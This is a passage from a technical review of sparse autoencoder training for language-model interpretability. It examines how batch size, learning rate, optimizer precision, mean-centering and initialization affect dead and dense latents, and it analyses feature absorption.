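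Stronger evidence comes from a 2024 study of end-to-end SAEs, in which researchers varied the learning rate on three layers of GPT-2 small. They trained the SAEs on about 410 million tokens with batches of 16,384 and did not reinitialize dead latents. Learning rates above the default of 0.0005 left fewer latents alive for the same effect on the language model's loss. This held for conventional SAEs and more strongly for end-to-end ones. The researchers considered having fewer live latents an advantage because they wanted to explain the model with as few as possible, but it would be a drawback for anyone who wants to use the full dictionary.

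The learning rate changed how much of the dictionary was used, while a common measure of quality stayed the same. However, the researchers compared SAEs at equal loss, not at equal L0, and at high learning rates L0 tended to fall and then climb steadily during training. They also counted a latent as alive only if it fired within 500,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would fail this test 61% of the time, so some of the latents counted as dead could have been firing rarely.

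In the one-layer runs from 2023, lower learning rates also killed fewer latents early in training. But the SAEs trained at lower rates seemed to settle at a higher L0 with no better effect on the language model's loss. Many of the runs stopped early, and the person who ran them had little confidence in the result.

A much larger set of runs shows no such clear pattern. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with 196,608 latents on Gemma 7B, at batch size 4,096, and periodically reinitialized latents that almost never fired. They conclude that latent death is unpredictable. Their published results include 14 pairs of runs with the same layer, position in the layer and sparsity coefficient λ, where one run used a learning rate of 0.00075 and the other 0.001. Five of these pairs show how widely the results vary. The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer, and the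 MLP is a block of neurons within a layer.

| Activations | λ | Live latents at 0.00075 (L0) | Live latents at 0.001 (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 6 | 0.00003 | 38.9% (25.4) | 16.8% (18.1) |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 0.00005 | 25.8% (22.2) | 65.2% (29.5) |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 0.00003 | 35.6% (39.1) | 3.1% (25.2) |
| MLP, layer 13 | 0.00008 | 10.2% (1.4) | 73.1% (11.3) |
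| MLP, layer 20 | 0.00003 | 96.9% (56.8) | 46.3% (39.5) |

The lower learning rate left more latents alive in 10 of the 14 pairs. If the learning rate had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. Two runs on the layer 20 MLP with identical listed settings had 53% and 66% of their latents alive, so the learning rate doesn't explain all of the variation.

L0 is a better predictor of which run has more live latents. In 12 of the 14 pairs, the run with more live latents also had the higher L0, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Either could cause the other, but in both cases comparing learning rates at a fixed λ does not isolate their effect on dead latents. The two rates also differ by only a third, and the effect of a given rate may depend on properties of the activations, such as whether they are centered on zero.

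Based on these sweeps, a learning rate well above the best one probably reduces the number of live latents. The sweeps do not show how large the effect is at matched L0, and none of them measures feature splitting or absorption.

### Optimizer

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a report by chanind-goodfire from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the clearest case of an optimizer changing a dictionary. The experiments aimed to save memory by storing Adam's running averages, m and v, with fewer than the usual 32 bits per number. The data, architecture and loss function stayed the same. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on 500 million tokens in batches of 4,096.

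The full-precision JumpReLU SAE ended with an L0 of 17.3. Storing Adam's averages in 8 bits raised the L0 to 69.8, and adding stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the errors cancel on average, raised it to 86.3. The training loss did not reflect these increases.

JumpReLU reaches a low L0 by raising each latent's threshold during training, and 8-bit averages slowed that rise. With full-precision averages, the thresholds moved by 1.04η per update, close to the most that Adam normally allows. With 8-bit averages they moved by 0.078η, about 13 times less, because rounding removed most of each step. In a shorter test, chanind-goodfire kept only the thresholds' averages in full precision. L0 was 27, compared with 20 when all the averages were in full precision and 331 when all were in 8 bits.

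By the definition used here, this L0 is an optimization artifact. It is also relevant to dense latents, because a fourfold rise in L0 means that the average latent fires four times as often, although the report does not show how the increase was distributed across latents. However, the intervention was unusual, because rounding nearly stopped one group of weights from moving, which an ordinary choice of batch size or learning rate would not do. The full-precision result is also not necessarily the correct one, since the full-precision SAE was the furthest from the target L0 of 100.

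The main comparison used three seeds for most of the 8-bit recipes and for the full-precision baseline, but the test that traced the cause to the thresholds used only one seed and fewer tokens. Chanind-goodfire therefore treats the mechanism as a direction for further work rather than a settled result.

BatchTopK, by contrast, fixes L0. With it, 8-bit averages lowered the sae-probes score on Gemma 2 2B by 0.0027, less than the 0.0056 by which full-precision SAEs varied when only the seed differed. In a separate check, two runs with identical settings differed by 0.0084 even though the SAEs were almost equally accurate, so most of that difference came from fitting the probes. The benchmark could not have detected a drop of 0.0027.

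A test on a rare input, the first token of a sequence, did find a difference. These tokens produce unusually large activations, which the training data left out. Reconstruction error was 23 times as high with 8-bit averages as with full precision, and about twice as high with stochastic rounding. An SAE can therefore do well on standard benchmarks even if the optimizer has changed its behavior on inputs that the benchmarks rarely include. Studies of batch size could usefully include a similar test on rare features.

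*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) compares Adam with plain SGD in a much smaller model trained on images of handwritten digits. The model has 64 units, no decoder and no reconstruction loss. Its loss rewards having at least one unit that matches each image, and penalizes units that never vary or that duplicate one another. Oursland trained it with each optimizer at four learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, using three seeds at each rate.

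| Optimizer | Learning rate | Final loss | Accuracy of a classifier using the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0001 | −520 | 92.2% |
| SGD | 0.1 | −967 | 93.5% |
| Adam | 0.0001 | −745 | 92.9% |
| Adam | 0.1 | −1,420 | 93.1% |

In Oursland's runs, Adam reached a much lower loss, but the usefulness of the units barely changed. Gao and colleagues found equal losses but did not determine whether the latents differed. Neither result supports using the loss to judge a dictionary.

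All 64 units in this model died when the loss function had no penalty on units that never vary, and none died when the penalty was included. These tests used Adam at a single learning rate, so they do not show whether the optimizer would have mattered in a less extreme case. The results are also a poor guide to SAEs, because the model has no decoder and its penalty rules out dead units almost by design.

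Two other papers report large differences in speed. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) found that the optimizer Muon sometimes converged up to five times as fast as Adam on a related kind of autoencoder. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* tested a method based on natural gradients, which adjust each step to the geometry of the model. After 1,000 updates, this method matched the known features better than two versions with ordinary gradients did after 100,000. It also detected rare features better, but it changes how the latents compute their activations as well as how they learn. Speed matters for any comparison with a fixed token budget because the slower optimizer may leave rare latents undertrained.

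### Published recipes

Without direct tests, researchers choose batch sizes and learning rates largely by convention, and the conventions differ widely. Gao and colleagues describe batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens as typical of earlier work. Small batches remain common. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) uses 4,096 tokens, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic data with known features, recommends 1,024. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses 16,384 examples for SAEs on image models.

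The last column of the table gives η²/B relative to Anthropic's recipe. According to Malladi and colleagues' analysis, the variance of a weight's random movement per token is proportional to this ratio when noise dominates the gradient.

| Recipe | Batch size | Peak learning rate | Schedule | η²/B (Anthropic = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, ReLU baselines | 131,072 | 0.00005 to 0.0004 | Constant | 0.02 to 1 |
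| Anthropic | 32,768 | 0.0002 | Falls to zero over the last 20% | 1 |
| *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* | 16,384 | Chosen by sweep | 500 updates of warmup, then a cosine curve to zero | – |
| *Multilingual Steering by Design* | 4,096 | 0.00005 | Warmup, then decay over 3,000 of 30,000 updates | 0.5 |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 4,096 | 0.0001 | 1,000 updates of warmup, then constant | 2 |
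| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gated SAEs | 4,096 | 0.0003 | Warmup, repeated after each reinitialization of latents | 18 |
| Chanind-goodfire | 4,096 | 0.0003 | Falls over the last 20% | 18 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 1,024 | 0.0003 | Falls to zero over the last third | 72 |

Among the recipes with a single learning rate, η²/B varies by a factor of 144. A recipe with a smaller batch can have less noise per token if its learning rate is also lower. *Multilingual Steering by Design* has half as much noise per token as Anthropic's recipe, with a batch one-eighth the size. Learning rate schedules add to the differences, because a rate that falls to zero removes most of the random movement at the end of training, while a constant rate leaves it in the final weights.

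Every recipe in the table sets Adam's β₂ to 0.999, except the image recipe, which does not specify it. This means Adam's second-moment average, v, covers 128 times as many tokens in the recipe with the largest batch as in the one with the smallest. Gao and colleagues found no major benefit from tuning β₁ and β₂, but they judged this by the loss. Two SAEs from different rows of the table therefore differ in noise, schedule and optimizer memory as well as batch size, so comparing their dead latents would not show which of these caused any difference.

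## Dead latents: experiments that isolate the cause

Removing one suspected cause and counting how many latents still die is a more direct test than a sweep over batch sizes or learning rates. Researchers have done this for the mean of the activations, the starting weights, the optimizer and the loss function, but not for batch size.

### How many latents die

Because a silent latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, a single bad step can disable it for the rest of training.

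A large share of latents can be dead in wide dictionaries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and counted the latents that did not fire in 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The widest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only 11 times as many live ones, about 12 million. Width may not explain the whole difference, because the team also tuned the learning rate and calculated the length of the widest SAE's training run separately.

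When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small and used no remedies, up to 90% of the latents were dead. Even their SAE with 16 million latents had only 7% dead latents when they trained it with tied initialization and an extra loss called AuxK.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou trained TopK SAEs on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a protein structure predictor. Within the protein model ESM3, the share fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. The SAE settings were the same throughout, so the differences must have come from the activations.

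In the layers with many dead latents, a few entries of the activation vector were large and nearly constant across tokens. To see why this matters, let μ be the mean activation vector and wᵢ the encoder direction of latent i. At the start of training the biases are zero, so the latent's pre-activation is

wᵢ·x = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

The term wᵢ·μ is the same for every token. If one entry of x is always about 1,000 and the latent's weight for that entry is −0.01, the entry contributes about −10. If the rest of the sum varies by only about 1, the latent never fires, whereas with a weight of +0.01 it fires on every token.

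Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where σ is the vector of standard deviations of the individual entries. For random encoder directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the constant term varies between latents with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. The other term varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. Over N tokens, its largest value is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A latent whose constant term lies below −C‖σ‖/√d therefore never gets above zero, which gives

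share dead through ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

The dimension d cancels, so the formula applies to models of any size. In a TopK SAE with n latents, a latent must also be among the k largest on at least one token. When γ is large, nearly the same latents win on every token, and the share that never fires becomes

share that never enters the top k ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ), with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. With γ = 15, k = 64 and n = 8,192, the formulas predict that 39% of latents are below zero on every token and 98% never enter the top 64. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and in both cases about 98% of latents were dead at the start.

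The formulas also did well on synthetic data, where dead latents increased steadily with γ whether the researchers changed the mean or the standard deviation. Across 454 combinations of model and layer from 19 models, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for death through ReLU and 0.89 for death through TopK. The formula for ReLU predicts too many deaths when activations have heavy tails. In layer 29 of ESM3, the varying term typically reached 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, enough to activate some latents that the formula predicts are dead.

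The researchers normalized each token's activation vector before measuring γ, because unusually long vectors inflate σ even though scaling a whole vector does not change which latents rank highest on that token. Without this step, γ and latent death had a correlation of −0.61 across the layers of DINOv3-7B, an image model.

An uncentered mean is a weaker explanation for dead latents in language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, although most of their SAEs had only 8,192 latents. Gao and colleagues start b_pre near the center of the data, so their 90% dead latents probably have another cause.

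### Removing the mean

If the mean causes these deaths, subtracting it should prevent them. The simplest way is to start b_pre at the center of the activations, which is called mean-centering. For each model, the table gives the share of latents that were dead before training in the layer with the most deaths after centering. Effective rank, shown as a share of all dimensions, is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread.

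| Model and layer | Effective rank | Dead without centering | Dead with centering | Dead after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 46% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.1% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.4% | 99% | 21% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07% | 96% | 73% | 0% |

Centering continued to help during training. In layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents ended up dead without centering and about 25% with AuxK, while centering alone kept the share near zero. The extra live latents were also useful. A centered SAE with 2,048 latents matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentered SAE with 8,192 latents.

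The choice of center matters when a few tokens have extreme activations. In layer 3 of the image model DINOv3-B, centering on the mean raised the share of dead latents from 58% to 92%. Centering on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, lowered it to zero.

Centering also reduced the number of dead latents in JumpReLU SAEs, but the counts can be misleading if L0 changes. On AlphaFold3 and the genome model Evo1, the centered JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents but an L0 above 640, ten times the target.

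Evo1 is the main exception to the benefit of centering. Just 4 of the 4,096 principal components of its activations carry 99% of the variance. TopK selects latents aligned with these 4 directions on nearly every token, and about 58% of latents were still dead after training. Whitening, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, eliminated dead latents at the start. But it also changes the reconstruction loss so that errors in directions that originally varied little count as much as errors in the main ones.

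*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) found a milder version of this problem in language models. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream and most MLP outputs. In a set of published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank tended to have more dead latents.

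Wang and colleagues changed only the starting weights, projecting them onto the directions in which the activations vary most. With 32,768 latents, this brought dead latents close to zero and gave slightly better results than AuxK. The starting directions therefore matter, but Wang and colleagues do not establish how low rank leads to dead latents. For Evo1, the projection would have to keep only one or two dimensions, which would defeat the purpose of a large dictionary.

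### Why training repairs the problem slowly

An SAE that starts uncentered can learn the mean through its bias, but this takes many updates. Simon and colleagues tracked this on synthetic data at a batch size of 4,096. When γ was at most 5, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 updates. When γ was near 20, it reached only 90% after 2 million updates. When γ was 30 or more, it reached 50–70%, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

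At γ = 20, dead latents that had been outranked in TopK recovered within about 200,000 updates, even with a fixed bias, because the latents outranking them became less active. Dead latents that were below zero on every token recovered only when the bias was trainable.

The recovery also caused other latents to die. Latents aligned with the mean first grow to reconstruct it and then become less active, which makes room for others in the top k but pushes some active latents below zero. At γ = 20, new deaths through ReLU offset about half of the recoveries. At γ = 30, they offset nearly all of them, so the total number of dead latents barely changed.

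One reason the bias learns slowly is that it must move the whole distance to the mean, whereas a small change in an encoder weight has a large effect when the input is large. Another is that once some latents have learned to reconstruct the mean, little error remains to train the bias. With all other weights fixed, the bias reached about 99% of the mean in 120,000 updates at γ = 20, compared with 87% after a million in normal training.

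The distance to the mean can be very large in real models. AlphaFold3's mean has a length of about 80,000, compared with 500 in layer 9 of ESM3. In both cases, γ is about 15 and 98% of latents were dead at the start. Training reduced the dead share to 83% for ESM3 but did not reduce it for AlphaFold3.

The bias learned little of AlphaFold3's mean because Adam limits the size of each update. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest in the researchers' sweep, a bias entry can move by about 100 in 100,000 updates. Even if the mean were spread evenly over all 384 dimensions, each entry would need to move by about 4,100. The bias could therefore learn at most 2.4% of the mean, and in the experiment it learned less than 0.3%.

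### What batch size might change

Simon and colleagues did not compare batch sizes, so the effect of batch size on this process is an inference. Their standard run used 410 million tokens, in 100,000 updates of 4,096 tokens each. With a batch size of 131,072, the same tokens allow about 3,100 updates, so a bias entry could move by at most 3.1 at a learning rate of 0.001. Raising the learning rate by the square-root rule would increase this limit to 18. Only the linear rule would restore the standard run's limit of 100, and it would require a bias learning rate of 0.032.

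Early in training, nearly every token pushes the bias in the same direction, so averaging over more tokens improves each update only slightly and would not make up for having fewer updates. With a fixed token budget, a larger batch should therefore leave more latents dead if the activations are uncentered and their mean is large.

This effect should nearly disappear when b_pre starts at the center of the data. Scaling the activations down should also weaken it, because the bias has less far to move. Gao and colleagues do both, so their SAEs trained with batches of 131,072 should be largely unaffected. They note that the learning rate for b_pre should in theory be proportional to the scale of the data, but they found that a very wide range of values worked.

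Training centered and uncentered SAEs at both batch sizes would be a direct test. If only the uncentered SAEs had more dead latents at the larger batch size, slow learning of the bias would be the likely cause.

### Deaths during training

Latents that start out alive can also die during training. Simon and colleagues trained a centered ReLU SAE on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 with four strengths of L1 penalty. With the strongest penalty, about 80% of latents died, although the mean had caused no deaths at the start. These deaths come from the loss function, not from the optimizer or an uncentered mean.

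The evidence on learning rate is less clear. Simon and colleagues explain that large steps can make latents overshoot early in training and collapse, whether or not the activations are centered. But they describe the supporting experiment, on synthetic data with γ = 40, inconsistently. According to the plot's caption, centering kept dead latents below 6% over a hundredfold range of learning rates, but in the text, the learning rate alone raised the share from near zero to over 90%, with or without centering. Their main results fit the caption better, since the share of dead latents varied widely with the learning rate in uncentered SAEs but stayed low in centered ones.

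In that experiment, over 84% of latents were dead in the uncentered SAEs at every learning rate except the highest. This would be expected if the bias learns slowly, because it moves further at a higher learning rate. In a sweep on uncentered activations, large steps can therefore help the bias while harming individual latents. This may be one reason other learning-rate sweeps gave such irregular results.

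Experiments on ordinary networks isolate the role of noise better. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues added random noise to the weights of only the active units in an image classifier. More units died, which supports their view that noise makes death a one-way process. Most deaths came early in training, and few units recovered. If SAEs behave the same way, a larger batch should reduce deaths from noise, even though it slows the recovery of latents that an uncentered mean has silenced.

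Adam may also kill latents by continuing to move a weight after its gradient has fallen to zero. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) calls this "stale momentum". In its experiments, a ReLU network trained on small images with Adam or RMSProp, a related optimizer, lost up to 95% of its units with little effect on accuracy. SGD without momentum avoided the problem.

Stale momentum can't be the whole explanation, because RMSProp killed about as many units as Adam without moving units that were already dead. Like Adam, RMSProp takes a large step at the first nonzero gradient after a long run of zero gradients. This could explain the deaths under RMSProp, but the experiments did not test it separately.

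To reduce dead latents, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with SparseAdam instead of Adam. SparseAdam updates a weight and its running averages only when the weight's gradient is nonzero. On attention outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, a standard TopK SAE with about a million latents had 87% dead latents. Better starting directions reduced that share but left many latents dead. Adding SparseAdam brought it below 1% and gave the lowest reconstruction error.

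This is the strongest evidence here that the optimizer causes dead latents in SAEs, because switching to SparseAdam reduced their number without changing the data, architecture or loss function. SparseAdam stops updating a latent's weights while the latent is inactive and also keeps its average of squared gradients from shrinking, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

The result also suggests that, at the same learning rate, stale momentum is more likely to kill rare latents when batches are small. At a batch size of 4,096, a latent that fires on one token in 100,000 usually doesn't fire in the next few batches after a firing, so Adam's momentum keeps moving its weights with no new gradient to correct them. At 131,072, most batches contain another firing. Comparing Adam with SparseAdam at both batch sizes would test this inference.

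### Remedies that prevent death

Centering and better starting directions keep latents from starting out dead. Tied initialization sets each latent's encoder direction w parallel to its decoder direction d, which makes the latent more likely to stay active through the first updates. Training can then change the two directions separately.

A calculation shows why this could help. Suppose a single latent reconstructs x, and its encoder direction w and decoder direction d both have length 1. When the latent fires with activation z = w·x, it changes the squared error by −2z(d·x) + z². If d = w, the change is −z², so firing improves the reconstruction. If d is an unrelated random direction, d·x is zero on average, so firing increases the error by z² on average. Gradient descent then makes the latent less active, and it may die before d has moved to a useful direction.

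Gao and colleagues tested tied initialization and AuxK separately and together on SAEs with 2 million latents. With either method or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. Gao and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the combination. In another test with about 131,000 latents, tied initialization substantially lowered reconstruction error.

Anthropic sets each latent's initial encoder bias so that the latent fires on 10,000/n of the tokens, where n is the number of latents. In an SAE with 1 million latents, each one initially fires on 1% of tokens, so even a small batch contains many of its firings. Because the bias is chosen from real activations, it also compensates for a large mean. The sparsity penalty starts at zero and grows throughout training, which gives latents time to become useful before the penalty is strong. Anthropic considers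 the starting biases important for avoiding dead latents but gives no comparison without them.

Aligned training keeps the encoder and decoder directions of each latent related throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require that wᵢ·dᵢ = 1 for every latent. The motivation is that a single latent without a bias can reconstruct an input perfectly only if this product is 1. They train a free vector aᵢ and compute the encoder direction from it:

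wᵢ = aᵢ + dᵢ(1 − aᵢ·dᵢ)/‖dᵢ‖²

The formula adds just enough of dᵢ to make the product equal 1. The rest of the encoder direction remains free, whereas weight tying forces the encoder and decoder directions to be identical.

Brzozowski and Chung trained ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. About 20% of latents were dead with standard training, and almost none with aligned training. The improvement also appeared in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs and in runs ten times as long, on 500 million tokens. Weight tying reduced dead latents too but made reconstruction worse.

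Brzozowski and Chung say that their method prevents death instead of reviving latents. The equations support this, since the constraint gives a silent latent no new gradient. But a latent can still die, because the constraint doesn't fix its bias, and a product of 1 with its own decoder direction doesn't guarantee a positive pre-activation on real data. Their explanation for dead latents, that silencing a latent lowers the sparsity penalty with no drawback, also can't apply to TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

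All these runs used a batch size of 2,048 and a peak learning rate of 0.0003, so it is unknown whether aligned training would make the number of dead latents less sensitive to these settings. A baseline with tied initialization but without the constraint would show how much of the benefit comes from alignment at the start.

### Remedies that revive latents

AuxK gives dead latents a gradient by training them on the error that the live latents leave. Let e = x − x̂ be that error. AuxK selects the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to form a reconstruction ê of e. It then adds

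α‖e − ê‖²

to the loss, usually with α = 1/32. Gao and colleagues report that this increases the cost of training by only about 10%.

AuxK prevents some latents from dying, but it doesn't remove the cause of death and can't revive every dead latent. In the version that Simon and colleagues studied, latents with negative pre-activations still get no gradient. On their synthetic data, AuxK didn't help the bias learn the mean faster, but it kept the pre-activations of latents that TopK had not selected from falling below zero. This helped considerably at γ between 10 and 20. At γ of 30 or more, AuxK made little difference because most latents with negative pre-activations had started that way.

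MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs with AuxK on the weather model GraphCast, all with a batch size of 8,192 and a learning rate of 0.0003. SAEs with a smaller k, in which fewer latents fire per input, took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially when they had many latents, and some never revived them all. AuxK is therefore less likely to hide an effect of batch size on dead latents when L0 is low.

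A revived latent is also not necessarily useful. At around a million latents, AuxK left fewer dead latents than the better starting directions of Wang and colleagues, but its reconstruction error was higher. They conclude that the revived latents contributed little to the reconstruction. On synthetic data with known features, *SynthSAEBench* reports more dead latents at an L0 of 15 than at higher values, despite the auxiliary loss. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. The number of dead latents is therefore only a rough measure of how many latents the autoencoder uses.

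Resampling replaces dead latents instead of training them. In the version described in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the program draws a random input for each latent that has not fired, computes the input's reconstruction error and scales that error to length 1. It uses the resulting vector as the new decoder direction and one tenth of that vector as the new encoder direction, and sets the encoder bias to zero. According to Barez and colleagues, the version that Bricken and colleagues introduced uses inputs with high reconstruction errors.

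Resampling can revive a latent even when no gradient reaches it, but the latent may die again from the same cause. Gao and colleagues resampled four times in their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small and ended with about as few dead latents as in their TopK SAEs, or fewer. This shows that resampling can be part of a training setup that leaves few dead latents, but they did not train the same baselines without it to isolate its effect.

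Batch size also affects how many tokens pass between resamplings. Gao and colleagues tried intervals of 12,500 and 25,000 updates. At their batch size of 131,072, the shorter interval covers 1.6 billion tokens, but at a batch size of 4,096 it would cover only 51 million. A comparison of batch sizes that keeps the interval fixed in updates would therefore resample the small-batch SAE far more often per token.

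Ghost gradients, an earlier method related to AuxK, also give silent latents an artificial gradient. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, they partly helped with deaths during training but did not fix deaths caused by an uncentered mean. The researchers suspect that the artificial gradient becomes tiny when a latent's pre-activation is far below zero.

Anthropic's pre-activation loss acts on every silent latent, however far it is from firing. If aᵢ(x) is the pre-activation of latent i and θᵢ its threshold, the loss adds

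λ_P Σᵢ ReLU(θᵢ − aᵢ(x))‖dᵢ‖

(Anthropic's printed formula has the latent's output in place of aᵢ(x), but this would give the encoder of an inactive latent no gradient.) The loss raises the pre-activation and lowers the threshold until the latent fires, so it revives dead latents and can also act on rarely firing ones before they count as dead. Anthropic found it extremely helpful against dead latents but published no figures.

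For a dead latent, this push should depend more on the number of updates than on λ_P, because the latent gets almost no other gradient and Adam cancels a constant factor. Its encoder bias should therefore rise by about the learning rate, η, per update. At Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.0002 and batch size of 32,768, the bias would rise by 0.06 per 10 million tokens. At the same learning rate, it would rise by 0.49 with a batch size of 4,096 and by 0.015 with 131,072. By this calculation, the pre-activation loss revives latents more slowly with a larger batch unless the learning rate increases in proportion.

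## Dense latents, splitting and absorption: ablations and data with known features

Dense, split and absorbing latents all fire, unlike dead latents, so training keeps adjusting them. They may therefore persist because they lower the loss on the training data, rather than because the optimizer failed. Researchers have examined this by retraining SAEs with different data or a different loss function, and by training SAEs on artificial data whose features they chose.

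### Removing the subspace of the dense latents

Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on 1 billion tokens of activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that its dense latents span. They then set that part of every activation vector to zero and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, though it should have had them if training produced them regardless of the data. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still had many dense latents. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

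The directions of dense latents also suggest that they represent real signals. A latent's activation is never negative, so an SAE needs two latents with opposite directions to represent a signal that can be positive or negative. Most latents with a firing rate above 0.3 belonged to a pair whose encoder directions were nearly opposite, as were their decoder directions. A signal that is present at every token and positive half the time would give each latent in the pair a firing rate of about 0.5.

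Some of these latents also affect the model's predictions. In a published JumpReLU SAE for the same layer, about 40% of the dense latents detect directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Removing one such pair from the activations still made the model's predictions more confident. Other dense latents point along the SAE's decoder bias, which fits the earlier finding that a large activation mean can make latents fire on every token.

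Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The ablation cannot rule this out. If the subspace held many sparse features that the SAE combined into a few dense latents only under certain training settings, deleting the subspace would still remove those latents. All the SAEs in the experiment used one program's default settings. A stronger test would train SAEs on the intact activations at several batch sizes and learning rates, and check whether dense latents appear in the same subspace each time.

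In the first five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the number of latents with firing rates just above 0.05 or 0.1 jumps from layer to layer, while the numbers with rates above 0.2 and 0.3 do not. Sun and colleagues attribute the jumps to variability in SAE training, so moderately dense latents may depend more on the training run than very dense ones.

They also found that longer training does not remove dense latents, whose number levelled off within about 100,000 updates. Since training on 1 billion tokens took more than 100,000 updates, the batch size must have been below 10,000 tokens. At a batch size of 131,072, the same data would allow only about 7,600 updates. If the number of dense latents settles after a certain number of updates rather than tokens, a large-batch run could end too early for that to happen.

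### Dense latents from a loose sparsity limit

Gao and colleagues found that a large k can also produce dense latents. Their TopK SAEs begin to learn dense solutions as k approaches the width of the activation vector.

With a large enough k, an SAE can reconstruct activations without learning any features. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 numbers, so an SAE could use any 768 perpendicular directions and give each one a pair of opposite latents, 1,536 in all. On every token, exactly one latent in each pair fires, so with k = 768 the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. Each latent fires on about half of all tokens, and none needs to match a feature. If the activations have independent, normally distributed components of equal variance, the same dictionary leaves an error of only 2% of the variance at k = 512 but 61% at k = 64, where learning sparse features can therefore reduce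 the error much more.

This kind of density comes from the sparsity setting and would appear even in data without any dense signal. The ablation by Sun and colleagues kept the sparsity setting fixed and changed the data. Dense latents can therefore come from either the sparsity setting or the data. The optimizer can also contribute indirectly in a JumpReLU SAE, where low-precision Adam averages raised L0 severalfold.

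### Why absorption lowers the sparsity penalty

Let a and b be perpendicular features of length 1, where b occurs only when a does. For example, a could be "starts with S" and b could be the word "short". A token with both features has the activation vector a + b. If each feature has its own latent, both fire with activation 1, so L0 = 2 and L1 = 2. A single latent with the merged direction (a + b)/√2 can reconstruct the token equally well on its own, with activation √2. This reduces L0 to 1 and L1 to about 1.41.

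The merged latent replaces the latent for b, so the dictionary doesn't grow. But the latent for a no longer fires on "short", which is absorption. The replacement works because b never occurs without a. Otherwise the SAE would need a third latent for b alone.

Suppose a is present on 25% of tokens and b on 5%. Merging them lowers the average L0 from 0.30 to 0.25 and the average L1 from 0.30 to 0.27, regardless of the optimizer.

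Absorption can also be partial. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, describe it with a number α between 0 and 1, the share of a that the second latent takes over on tokens with both features. In the example above, such a token has

L1 = (1 − α) + √(1 + α²)

This falls throughout, from 2 at α = 0 to 1.41 at α = 1. The drop is fastest at the start, so with an L1 penalty even a slight move toward absorption lowers the loss.

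Jin and colleagues formalize the argument in a lemma, which states that both the L1 penalty and TopK favor absorption over separate latents at equal reconstruction. For TopK, however, the proof compares only no absorption (α = 0) with full absorption (α = 1). Full absorption reduces the number of active latents, but partial absorption doesn't, because both latents still fire. The lemma therefore doesn't show that each step toward full absorption helps under TopK.

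The lemma also assumes that one merged direction can reconstruct every token with both features, which requires a and b to occur in a fixed ratio. If the strength of b varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the merged latent leaves an average squared error of 0.02, or about 1% of the squared length of the activation. Two separate latents would leave none. Absorption therefore adds the least error when the specific feature has a nearly constant strength, as a feature for a single word might.

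### How researchers measure absorption

Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption while testing how well latents detect a token's first letter. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter directly from the activations. They looked for tokens on which the probe was right but the main latents for that letter did not activate. They counted such a token as absorption if another latent, partly aligned with the probe's direction, accounted for most of the letter's effect on the model. According to Jin and colleagues, Chanin's team found absorption in hundreds of SAEs.

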